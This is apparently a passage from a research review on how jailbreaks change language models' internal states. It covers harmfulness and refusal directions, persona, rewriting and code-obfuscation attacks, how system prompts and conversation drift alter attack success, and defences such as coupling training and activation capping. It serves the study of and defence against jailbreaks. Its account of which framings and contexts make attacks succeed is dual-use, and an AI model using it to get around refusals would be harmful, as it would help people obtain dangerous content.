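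Harmfulness accounts for much of the jailbreak vectors' effect in three of the models. Removing the harmfulness component from the vectors reduced their advantage over a random vector by about 70% in the two Vicuna models and by about half in Qwen. The removal made almost no difference in MPT, which fits the finding that MPT's jailbreak vectors did not clearly point away from harmfulness. In general, the vectors stayed nearly as similar to one another after the removal, so most of their similarity has little to do with harmfulness.

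Attacks that hide the request among unrelated writing tasks lowered the harmfulness reading most, but they were not the most successful. One of them worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B, while a persona attack on Qwen lowered the reading less and worked on about 96%. The size of the drop is therefore a poor predictor of a harmful response.

### The harmfulness-refusal plane

A single score can't distinguish an attack that hides the harm from one that only prevents the refusal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) plotted each prompt by two scores, the harmfulness projection at the last instruction token and the refusal projection at a later template token.

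In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions overlap most around layer 12 and separate in the late layers, so the main plot uses layer 27 of 32. The plot shows only successful prompts, from three kinds of attack. In persona framing, the attacker asks the model to play a character without restrictions. In semantic rewriting, another language model keeps rephrasing the request until it works. In code obfuscation, the attacker hides the request inside a programming task.

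| Prompt | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Harmless request | Low | Low |
| Persona framing | High | Low |
| Semantic rewriting | Below zero | High |
| Code obfuscation | Low | Low |

The persona result agrees with *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which found that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A harmfulness score would catch these prompts. Neither a harmfulness score nor a refusal score would catch code obfuscation, which puts the model in nearly the same internal state as a harmless prompt.

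The model answered semantically rewritten prompts even though they had a high refusal projection. This is hard to explain if the projection determines whether the model refuses, as Arditi and colleagues' interventions suggest. Chua and colleagues argue that all three attacks commit the model to complying before it writes anything, but this does not explain how it complies while the refusal projection is high.

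Layer 27 may be too late, with the projection there only reflecting an outcome already determined in earlier layers. Refusal may also depend on other directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues' independent refusal directions suggest. Or the score may partly measure something other than refusal. Adding a little more of the refusal direction on these prompts would help separate the explanations. If the model was already close to refusing, a small addition should make it refuse.

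Chua and colleagues derived the directions using 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a list of short instructions for harmful acts, and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The two sets differ in topic, length and style as well as harm, so the directions may partly track those differences, which makes the third explanation worth considering.

Their layer-by-layer results partly support this worry. Semantic rewriting lowered the harmfulness score in nearly all layers, but most strongly in layers 0 to 4 and 28 to 32. The first few layers do little to combine a prompt's words into meaning, so the large drop there seems to reflect the change in wording more than a change in perceived harm. Chua and colleagues instead suggest that the score drops because the rewritten requests resemble educational questions. Directions from matched pairs, like those of Ball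 and colleagues, would be a fairer test.

The pattern is also less clear in Qwen2.5 7B. Persona framing and semantic rewriting both scored moderate to high on both axes, and persona prompts lay closer to the plain harmful requests. Code obfuscation again overlapped with harmless prompts. The position of each type of prompt on the plane therefore has to be measured separately for each model.

### Harm recognition during the response

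To study what happens once the model starts writing, Chua and colleagues then averaged hidden states over the first 32 response tokens and computed two new directions. The response-side harmfulness direction points from harmless responses to harmful ones, and the response-side refusal direction points from harmful responses to refusals. They ablated the prompt-side refusal direction during generation to get harmful responses from a model that would normally refuse.

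Responses to persona framing and semantic rewriting scored high on both new directions, even though semantic rewriting had lowered the prompt's harmfulness score. Responses to code obfuscation scored moderately. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects harmful content while writing it, but too late to change the response.

The high refusal scores are odd, because a harmful response should be at the low end of a direction that points from harmful responses to refusals. The scores also come from the token where each category's signal peaked, so they look stronger than scores from a typical token would. By then the model has already written part of a harmful answer, so its states may simply reflect that text. The harmfulness signal could still help a monitor that reads responses as they are generated, but it can't help with a prediction made before the first token.

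### Training the two signals to rise together

If jailbreaks work by separating harmfulness from refusal, then training a model to keep them together should stop persona framing and semantic rewriting. It should do less against code obfuscation, which leaves little of either signal to build on. HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a fine-tuning method based on this idea. For each harmful prompt, it adds a penalty of

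$$\max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities between the model's states and the two directions. A persona prompt with values of 0.6 and 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the missing refusal signal. A similar penalty applies to the response, and the model also trains on examples of refusals.

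The results fit the prediction. Chua and colleagues had a language model rate the harm in each response from 1 to 5, then rescaled the average to between 0 and 1. They call this score an attack success rate, but it is not the share of attacks that worked. On Llama, the score fell from 0.47 to 0.06 for semantic rewriting, but it fell only from 0.35 to 0.29 for code obfuscation. The average across all four attacks tested fell from 0.43 to 0.09.

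Much of this improvement came without the coupling. Training on refusals, with a penalty for changing the model's behavior on harmless prompts, lowered the average over three attacks from 0.49 to 0.23, and adding the coupling lowered it to 0.12. In Qwen, coupling the signals in the prompt alone reduced code obfuscation more than coupling them in the response alone, even though, according to the diagnosis, the prompt contains almost no harm signal to couple. The method's success is therefore only modest evidence for the explanation behind it.

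### Roleplay with matched harmless requests

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, used better-matched prompts to study persona attacks. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and placed both in the same roleplay framings. Subtracting the model's state on one prompt from its state on the other then cancels out the framing.

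Let $r$ be the average harmful state minus the average harmless one for plain requests, and $\delta$ the same difference under roleplay. Apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, their score is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{r \cdot r}.$$

A score near 1 means the difference between harmful and harmless requests kept about its original strength along the original direction, while a score near 0 means it mostly disappeared along that direction. For example, with $r = (2, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.5, 1)$, the score is 1 / 4 = 0.25.

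They calculated $\rho$ over the words of the request and again over the template tokens just before the response. The figures below come from the late layers of three models on AdvBench requests.

| Outcome under roleplay | Score at the request | Score just before the response |
|---|---|---|
| Model stops refusing | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| Model still refuses | Not compared here | 0.26 to 0.30 |

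The model still separates harmful from harmless requests where it processes them, but much of the difference is gone by the point where it starts to answer. More of the difference is lost when the jailbreak works. This supports HARC's persona result, and wording is a much less likely explanation here.

However, the high score at the request is partly guaranteed, because each framing ends with further instructions that come too late in the prompt to affect the states at the request's tokens. Adding those instructions to the fictional scenario raised harmful compliance by an average of 53.7 percentage points when there was no persona. Another problem is that the plain prompts had a system message and the roleplay prompts did not. This did not affect Gemma, whose template does not accept system messages, and Gemma showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 and 0.11.

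When Chowdhury and colleagues restored the lost difference just before the response, refusals returned, in some settings for every request. They treat this result as exploratory because they computed and tested the edit on the same requests. On separate requests, they reversed the average shift that the scenario causes. This reduced harmful compliance but also raised refusals of the harmless twins by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. An edit can therefore restore refusal without restoring the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, so the subtraction results of Ball and colleagues should also be read with caution.

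### When an image causes the shift

Vision-language models accept images along with text, and adding an image can make them answer a harmful request that they would otherwise refuse. Even a blank image raised the jailbreak success rate of one such model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, by 28%. Images allow a very clean comparison because the text can stay exactly the same. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, measured the difference between the state with the image and the state without it:

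$$\Delta h = h(\text{image}, \text{text}) - h(\text{text}).$$

Most of this shift may just reflect what is in the picture. To isolate the part related to jailbreaking, they computed a direction $d$ from the average state of harmful prompts that the model refused to the average state of those it answered. That part is the projection $s = d \cdot \Delta h$. Dividing $s$ by the length of $\Delta h$ gives the share of the shift that lies along $d$. In the earlier example, the shift (3, 4) has a projection of 3 on (1, 0), so the normalized value is 3 / 5 = 0.6.

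Normalized values were usually above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. Refused harmful prompts had smaller values than successful jailbreaks. When Wei and colleagues covered images with varying amounts of noise, the clearer images produced larger shifts and higher attack success rates. So did images that matched the text more closely. Projections on the direction separated jailbreaks from refusals with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and late layers.

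They then removed the jailbreak-related part whenever the normalized value exceeded 0.2:

$$\hat{h} = h - s\,d.$$

In the example, this subtracts 3 from the first number and leaves the movement of 4 in the second. On one set of harmful prompts with images, the attack success rate for LLaVA fell from 84.9% to 12.4%. Performance on two ordinary benchmarks did not change, and on a third it fell from 32.1 to 31.6. Adding the direction to prompts the model had refused turned between 68% and 80% of them into jailbreaks. Unlike the edits that made Gemma refuse harmless requests, this edit leaves most harmless inputs alone because they fall below the threshold.

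Wei and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes the harm but fails to refuse. Their evidence is that harmful and harmless inputs formed separate groups, and that jailbroken responses often included warnings about the law or safety. But the harmless inputs came from a different dataset, a weakness HARC shares, and the warnings could mean that the model recognized the harm only after it started writing. The separation between refused and answered prompts is more convincing because both groups came from the same harmful datasets. The method needs an image to remove, so it doesn't protect against text-only jailbreaks.

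### One mechanism or several

In these studies, successful jailbreaks change the model's state before it answers, and editing that state can bring refusals back. The findings differ on whether all jailbreaks change it in the same way. Ball and colleagues see a shared mechanism in which lower perceived harmfulness is central but not the only factor. Each of the three attacks in HARC changed the two scores differently. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes on 35 attack methods. They interpret the probes' frequent failures on methods left out of training as evidence of distinct mechanisms.

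Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that the reason a jailbreak works may even differ from prompt to prompt. Their method, LOCA, compares one successful jailbreak with the plain version of the same request, which the model refuses. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many simpler components, some of which people can interpret. At each step, LOCA picks the component and token where copying the value from the plain request into the jailbreak should bring the first-token probabilities closest to those of the refusal. It makes that change, recalculates and repeats.

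In early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes were enough on average to restore the first token of the refusal. For one jailbreak that used a persona, two changes in a middle layer were enough. One strengthened a component that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a component that responds to harmless requests for code. So a single attack may both hide harm and make the request look like ordinary programming. The labels for these components are uncertain, and Kumar and Ahuja could not interpret one of the changes in an earlier layer. Restoring the first token also doesn't guarantee a full refusal.

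The studies disagree most clearly about personas. Ball and colleagues found that personas lower the harmfulness a model perceives, while Chua and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues found that it stays high. Part of the disagreement could come from where each study measured harmfulness. Chowdhury and colleagues measured it at the words of the request, and Ball and colleagues measured it at the end of the whole instruction, which may be part of the attack's text. The signal could be strong at the request and weaker by the end. But Chua and colleagues also used the last instruction token, so their disagreement with Ball and colleagues must have another source, such as the models, the layers or the prompts used to find the directions.

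The dispute over a shared mechanism is partly due to researchers asking different questions. Ball and colleagues tested whether one edit can stop many kinds of jailbreak, and Kirch and colleagues tested whether one pattern can predict which jailbreaks will succeed. Both results could hold if refusal depends on a common step that different attacks prevent in different ways. Until that is settled, it is safer to report harmfulness and refusal separately for each attack type. Averaging persona framing with semantic rewriting on Llama would show a moderate drop in both scores, which neither attack produces.

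## How ordinary instructions and conversations move the model

The text before a harmful request can change the model's response even if none of that text concerns harm. It includes everything the user and the model have already written, and usually a system prompt, which contains instructions the operator places before the conversation. Jailbreak vectors measure how an attacker's wording moves the model. To measure the effect of context, researchers keep that wording fixed and change the text before it.

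### The same attack under different system prompts

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested seven open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They prepared jailbreaks for 50 harmful AdvBench requests with each model in its default configuration, then sent the same jailbreaks to the model under five system prompts. Each system prompt described a person with one of the Big Five personality traits, using wording from earlier work on personality in language models.

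They used three kinds of attack. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request. LAA searches for a suffix that makes compliance more probable, and AutoDAN evolves human-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. GPT-4 judged the responses and agreed with human annotators on 92% of a test sample. The models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling can't explain the differences. The table shows the attack success rate for some combinations.

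| Model and attack | Default | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, LAA | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN | 16% | 16% | 16% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Llama 2 13B, LAA | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LAA | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN | 54% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 2% | 48% |

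Without a jailbreak, the harmful requests had a 0% success rate under every system prompt, but the personality prompts changed how well an attack worked.

The direction of the change is hard to guess from the prompt. The conscientiousness prompt describes someone disciplined and cautious, yet it raised LAA's success rate against Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%. It did not change AutoDAN's success rate against the same model. The agreeableness prompt cut AutoDAN's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%, but no trait protected every model against every attack.

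At least one personality prompt raised attack success in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. But chance alone would give a count of 17 or 18 (ignoring ties), because if the six conditions were interchangeable, the default would have the highest rate about one time in six. The size of the largest changes is much better evidence that the prompts have an effect. When Park and colleagues repeated the LAA test on Llama 2 7B with 520 requests, the conscientiousness prompt still raised the success rate from 1.5% to 53.9%.

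The jump from 2% to 58% is an extreme case that depends on the requests and the sampling temperature. On two other benchmarks, LAA never succeeded against Llama 2 7B under any of the system prompts. Those tests used a cruder judge that looks for refusal phrases, but the judge does not explain the difference, because success also rose from 2% to 56% on AdvBench under the same judge. At temperature 1, LAA's success rate in the default configuration was 20%, and the differences between system prompts were smaller.

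A personality prompt's effect depends on its wording as well as its trait. For Llama 2 13B under LAA, Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each personality prompt. The traits kept the same order, from openness with the highest average success rate to agreeableness with the lowest, and the choice of trait explained 73.5% of the variance. But each trait's average was higher than the rate for its original prompt. Tested with the original wording alone, agreeableness would have appeared to protect the model, because that prompt lowered attack success from 14% to 6%, but its paraphrases raised the rate to 18.4% on average.

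Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts that ordinary users had shared online. With Llama 2 13B, a philosophy tutor role raised LAA's success rate from 14% to 64%, and a performance engineer role lowered it to 4%. With Llama 2 7B, all 15 roles raised it from 2% to between 10% and 86%. The five personality prompts also raised it for that model, so the default condition, which is often the only one that safety tests use, may be the unusual one.

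### Predicting the differences from the last prompt token

Park and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 13B's hidden states could predict which jailbreaks would work under LAA. Fifty requests in six conditions gave 300 examples. For each example, they saved the hidden state at the last prompt token, then trained a logistic probe to separate successful from failed jailbreaks. On held-out examples, the probe's AUROC was 0.971 to 0.976, depending on the layer.

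The probe's reported performance may overstate how well it would do on new requests. Each request appears six times in the data. Park and colleagues say they balanced the training and test groups by outcome, but they don't mention keeping all versions of a request in the same group. If versions were split between the groups, the probe could score well partly by recognizing requests that had succeeded under another system prompt.

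They also averaged the projections in each condition and compared the averages with the attack success rates. The correlation was 0.94, but it comes from only six conditions in one model. With so few conditions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.54 to 0.99.

Much of the correlation also follows from the AUROC. Suppose successful jailbreaks have an average projection of 2 and failed ones an average of −2, whatever the system prompt. A condition with 38% success then averages 0.38 × 2 − 0.62 × 2 = −0.48, and a condition with 6% success averages −1.76. These averages would correlate perfectly with attack success, but they would add no information beyond the probe's results on single requests.

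When applied to the 15 user-written roles without retraining, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.890 and its correlation to 0.61, which corresponds to 37% of the variance between roles. A probe trained on the user-written roles reached an AUROC of 0.943 and a correlation of 0.85. So the first probe had learned something general, but probably also some features specific to the personality prompts, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

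They call the probe's direction refusal-related, but they did not add it to the hidden states or ablate it. The results therefore don't show that system prompts change attack success by moving the model along this direction. As Marks and Tegmark found for truth, a direction found by logistic regression can classify well and still have little effect when added to a model.

### A score for sensitivity to the system prompt

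Park and colleagues summarize the variation between conditions with a State Sensitivity Indicator:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = 1 - 2\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(q_s - \bar q)^2},$$

where $q_s$ is the attack success rate in condition $s$, written as a fraction, $\bar q$ is the average rate and $S$ is the number of conditions. The square root is the standard deviation. Rates between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the indicator runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the system prompt makes no difference.

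For Llama 2 7B under LAA, the six rates are 0.02, 0.14, 0.58, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.44, with an average of 0.24. The squared differences from the average add up to 0.24, and dividing by 6 gives 0.04. The standard deviation is 0.2, so the indicator is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Llama 3.1 8B has almost the same score (0.621) under the same attack, but for the opposite reason. All five personality prompts lowered its attack success rate from the default 90%. Testing only the default configuration would understate the risk for Llama 2 7B and overstate it for Llama 3.1 8B, and the indicator doesn't distinguish these cases. A high score doesn't mean a model is safe either. Vicuna 7B scores 0.977 because LAA works on it 94% to 98% of the time in every condition. Reports that use the indicator should also include the highest attack success rate.

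### An axis for the assistant persona

Each turn of a conversation adds new context, even though the system prompt stays fixed. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a scale to track a model through a conversation by measuring how close it is to its usual manner as a helpful assistant.

They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. With five system prompts per character and 240 questions, each character gave 1,200 responses. A language model judge rated how fully each response stayed in character. Lu and colleagues then averaged the hidden states over the response tokens to get a vector for each character, and computed another average from the model's ordinary responses to the same questions. The axis is the difference of means

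$$d = \mu_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the vector for character $k$ and $K$ is the number of characters that the model played fully. A high projection means that the model is close to its default persona.

The axis is not just a product of the subtraction chosen to compute it. The direction along which the character vectors differ most from one another, calculated without the default assistant, had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis in the middle layer of each model. The default assistant lay close to one end of this direction.

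It is less certain what the axis represents. *Many Are My Names* (2026) built a similar direction from assistant and roleplay responses but used it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true assistant direction. It found internal components that were almost inactive when the model answered as the assistant, more active in roleplay and most active in stories. Strengthening or weakening these components moved the model along the scale. A low projection may therefore be partly due to the model writing fiction, which is usually harmless.

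### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues next simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and repeated the experiment with three models as the user. In coding and writing conversations, the target models stayed close to the default persona. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they drifted far from it. This happened for all three target models and all three simulated users, although real people may write differently.

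Requests for a bounded task, a technical explanation, or an edit kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away from that end.

Ordinary requests can also move a jailbroken model back toward its normal state. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play an information broker who helped with insider trading, and Qwen's projection dropped. After several requests for plain explanations, the projection returned to the normal range. Qwen then refused the next harmful question in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones.

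The finding about coding may not extend to long sessions with coding agents. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, took a real session of 1,242 user turns and copied its history at up to 12 points. They gave each copy to a model, followed by an unrelated question such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. In 17 of 23 models, the real history lowered a 0-to-3 score for sounding like the standard assistant by at least 0.30. The drop often appeared by the first point measured instead of building gradually.

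Lu and colleagues recorded hidden states while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues scored the style of its answers to personal questions afterward. Neither result shows that coding makes a model more willing to help with something harmful. The filler would still be useful for measuring hidden states, because it provides a comparison prompt that separates the effect of a long history's content from the effect of its length.

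### The latest message and the earlier conversation

Lu and colleagues also tested how much the model's position depends on the latest user message. They turned 15,000 messages into text embeddings and fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights). The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next response's position on the axis ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variance in the change in position since the previous response ($R^2$ of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before.

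The low figure for the change is roughly what this conclusion predicts. The change depends on the previous position as well as the new one, and the latest message contains little information about how the previous message moved the model. If consecutive messages were unrelated, the embeddings would explain the change only half as well as they explain the position. Consecutive messages are usually similar, which lowers the figure further.

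The high figure for the position may have a simpler explanation. The messages came from four very different kinds of conversation, so an embedding that captured only the subject would predict part of the position. Lu and colleagues also point out that a user's message depends on the conversation so far. A more direct test of whether history matters would be to add the previous position to the regression and check how much the prediction improves.

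Conversation history does seem to matter when the user is hostile. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe responses fell from nearly 100% in the opening turns to about 45% by the eleventh. Much later in the conversations, the user messages became safer. The model's responses should then have recovered if only the latest message mattered, but they did not. However, a user can still pursue a harmful goal through hints or references to earlier turns in a message that a classifier labels safe, so the earlier context may not be the whole cause.

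### From drift to harmful responses

Drift matters for safety only if it changes how the model responds to harmful requests. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model received one of the 275 roles and one of ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 openings. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions and calculated the share of harmful responses.

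The projection of the first response on the axis correlated with that share at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so it explains only 15% to 27% of the variance between openings. Openings that left the model near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful responses. Farther away, the rate depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful responses more often. Distance from the default persona therefore doesn't show which persona the model has moved toward, which also affects how often it gives harmful responses.

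The timing of the measurement limits what it can predict. The hidden states come from the tokens of the first response, so they can't be used to predict whether that response will be harmful. They are available before the second response, but they contain nothing about the harmful question because the user has not asked it yet. Each opening therefore has the same measurement for all 440 questions, which can predict only the average risk after that opening. To predict the risk for a particular question, the natural place to measure is the last prompt token of the second turn.

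### Steering and capping

Lu and colleagues then steered the models by adding multiples of the axis to their hidden states. They tested this on 1,100 persona jailbreaks. The jailbreaks made the three models give harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the personas.

Steering toward the assistant end significantly reduced harmful responses, and steering away from it increased them slightly. Models steered toward the assistant end usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, such as suggesting a boycott instead of sabotage. They did not refuse much more often, whereas adding a refusal direction makes models decline.

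Constant steering changes every response, including those that were already close to the default. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the projection is too low:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed, so capping sets a minimum, despite its name. Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 2$. A state of (0.5, 3) has a projection of 0.5, which is 1.5 too low, so capping changes it to (2, 3). A state of (4, 3) stays as it is.

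Lu and colleagues collected 912,000 responses, both in and out of character, and found that the best threshold was the 25th percentile of the responses' projections. This is close to the average for the model's ordinary responses. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, which would lower a starting rate of 65% to about 26%. Capping caused no overall loss on four tests of ordinary abilities.

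The result may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold and layers by testing many settings on these same jailbreaks and ability tests. They checked the chosen settings by replaying a few long conversations. In one, a simulated user in distress talked about leaving the world behind. The ordinary Llama model endorsed the idea, but with capping it recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people.

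These experiments provide evidence that moving the model along the axis changes harmful behavior. There is no such evidence for Park and colleagues' probe. The experiments don't show that all drift works this way, and none of the three models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning.

### How examples in the prompt add up

Context can also contain examples of how to answer. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) developed a formula for how the effect of such examples grows with their number. They asked models yes-or-no questions about whether a statement was something the model would say. They put up to 128 examples before each question, all answered in line with one persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist.

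The formula treats the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses. Under $c$, the right way to answer is as the persona, and under $c'$ it is not. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a prompt $x$:

$$\log\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(c')} + \log\frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x \mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right is the model's starting log odds, $b$, which is negative for a persona that the model normally avoids. The second is the evidence from the examples. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, $N$. Earlier research found instead that each new example adds less than the one before. If the $n$th example adds $A n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the total is approximately

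$$\int_0^N A n^{-\alpha}\,dn = \frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Steering with strength $m$ adds a further $am$, so the log odds are

$$L = b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

and the probability of an answer that fits the persona is $1/(1+e^{-L})$.

The crossover point is the number of examples at which this probability reaches 50%. That happens when $L = 0$, or $\gamma N^{1-\alpha} = -(b + am)$. Solving for $N$ gives

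$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b + am}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The formula applies only while $b + am$ is negative. Otherwise the model favors the persona before seeing any examples.

With invented values of $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and no steering, the crossover point is $(6/1.5)^2 = 16$ examples.

| Examples | Evidence | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
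| 4 | 3 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 9 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 16 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 36 | 9 | 3 | 95% |

Steering that adds 1.5 to the log odds lowers the crossover point to $(4.5/1.5)^2 = 9$ examples, and steering that subtracts 1.5 raises it to 25.

The same amount of evidence changes the probability by very different amounts depending on where the model starts. Going from 0 to 4 examples and going from 9 to 25 both add 3 to the log odds, but the first raises the probability by less than 5 percentage points and the second by 64. A context can therefore change the log odds a lot without visibly affecting the output, and a small further change can then have a large effect.

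This might explain why Park and colleagues' personality prompts had no visible effect on plain harmful requests. Their largest effect, a rise in success rate from 2% to 58%, is an increase of 4.2 in log odds. If a plain request had a 0.01% chance of success, the same increase would raise it to only about 0.7%, which a test with 50 requests would usually miss. The calculation treats all requests as equally risky, and nobody has tested the explanation. If it is right, a 0% success rate on plain requests is only weak evidence that a system prompt has not moved the model.

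### How far the formula reaches

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four parameters separately for each model and persona, then predicted behavior at steering strengths left out of the fitting. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the model's probabilities and 0.97 for the crossover points. Results were similar for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, though Qwen's crossover correlation was lower, at 0.91. The formula also fitted Llama 3.1 70B, but that model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

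These correlations come from a narrow test. The held-out data used the same personas and numbers of examples as the fitted data, and only the steering strength differed. The formula was also fitted to averages over 100 sets of examples, so it may be less accurate for any one prompt. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers toward 50%. Answering "yes" to a ruthless statement is also not the same as giving harmful help. The result is a curve fitted to a few behaviors, whereas the theorem on prompt length and misbehavior concerns what prompts could do in principle.

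Effects may also add in log space for other kinds of context. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, measured prompt shifts using the log probabilities that models give to a fixed set of responses, without hidden states. They repeated the prompt, added a phrase that encourages step-by-step reasoning, or did both. The shift from doing both was roughly the sum of the two separate shifts. These changes were unrelated to harm, so we don't yet know whether the effects of a persona and a jailbreak add in the same way. Park and colleagues found that the same persona had a large effect on one attack and none on another, which is a reason not to assume that they do.

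Ordinary conversations also lack the steady buildup of evidence that the formula assumes. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's ratings of emotions and genres as it read stories one sentence at a time. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, so the number of sentences alone could not have predicted them. Linear probes on the hidden states still could, and steering changed the ratings. In a real conversation, it is safer to measure the state at every turn than to extrapolate from the conversation's length.

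## Predicting whether the response will be harmful

A detector trained on hidden states learns to predict what its labels describe, so predicting whether a response will be harmful requires labels that describe responses. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained a small neural network on Llama 3.1 8B's final hidden state at the last prompt token, but its labels described whether each prompt was harmful, so the network detects harmful requests.

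### Two labels for each prompt

The two labels often disagree, as in these invented counts for 1,000 prompts:

| | Harmful response | Harmless response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Harmless-looking request | 10 | 590 | 600 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A detector that recognized harmful requests perfectly would flag 400 prompts and catch 40 of the 50 harmful responses, so its recall would be 80% but its precision only 10%. The model would refuse most of the other 360 flagged prompts. The 10 harmful responses the detector missed might include dangerous advice given in reply to a bland medical question. Its AUROC would be 1 for harmful requests and 0.71 for harmful responses. Response labels apply only to one model in one configuration, so they have to be collected again when either changes.

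In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that can recognize a risk also responds safely. They first asked the model to act as a safety gate and judge harmful prompts from a moderation dataset. They then sent it each prompt without the safety-gate instructions, and an automated judge rated the response. For about 5% of all the harmful prompts, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 8B each called the prompt unsafe but still answered it harmfully. However, the safety-gate instructions also change the model's hidden states, so the model may have recognized some of these risks only because it was asked to judge the prompts.

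The detector that Yang and colleagues propose shows why the choice of label matters. It compares how probable the model finds a set of refusing openings and a set of agreeing ones:

$$s(x) = \ell_{\text{refuse}}(x) - \ell_{\text{agree}}(x),$$

where each $\ell$ is an average log probability per token. A high score counts as a sign of a harmful request. Scored against request labels, the method reached an average F1 of 78.6% to 86.1% on eight models.

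The same score can be misleading as a predictor of harmful responses, because among harmful requests a high score predicts a safe response. For example, a plain harmful request might give averages of −0.5 for refusing and −3 for agreeing, so the score is 2.5. If a jailbreak changes the averages to −2.5 and −1, the score drops to −1.5, and the detector treats the prompt as harmless even though a harmful response has become more likely.

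The openings also have to suit the model. With handwritten openings, AUROC for Qwen3 8B was 0.299, worse than guessing. An automatic search for better ones raised it to 0.840. The handwritten openings probably did poorly because Qwen3 writes out its reasoning first, so it rarely starts with either "Sure" or "Sorry".

### Expected harmfulness

Even with response labels, a single response is a poor target. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, use an average over possible responses instead. Their system, StreamGuard, is a text classifier that monitors a response while another model writes it. Its target after the first $t$ tokens is

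$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[O(x, y)\big],$$

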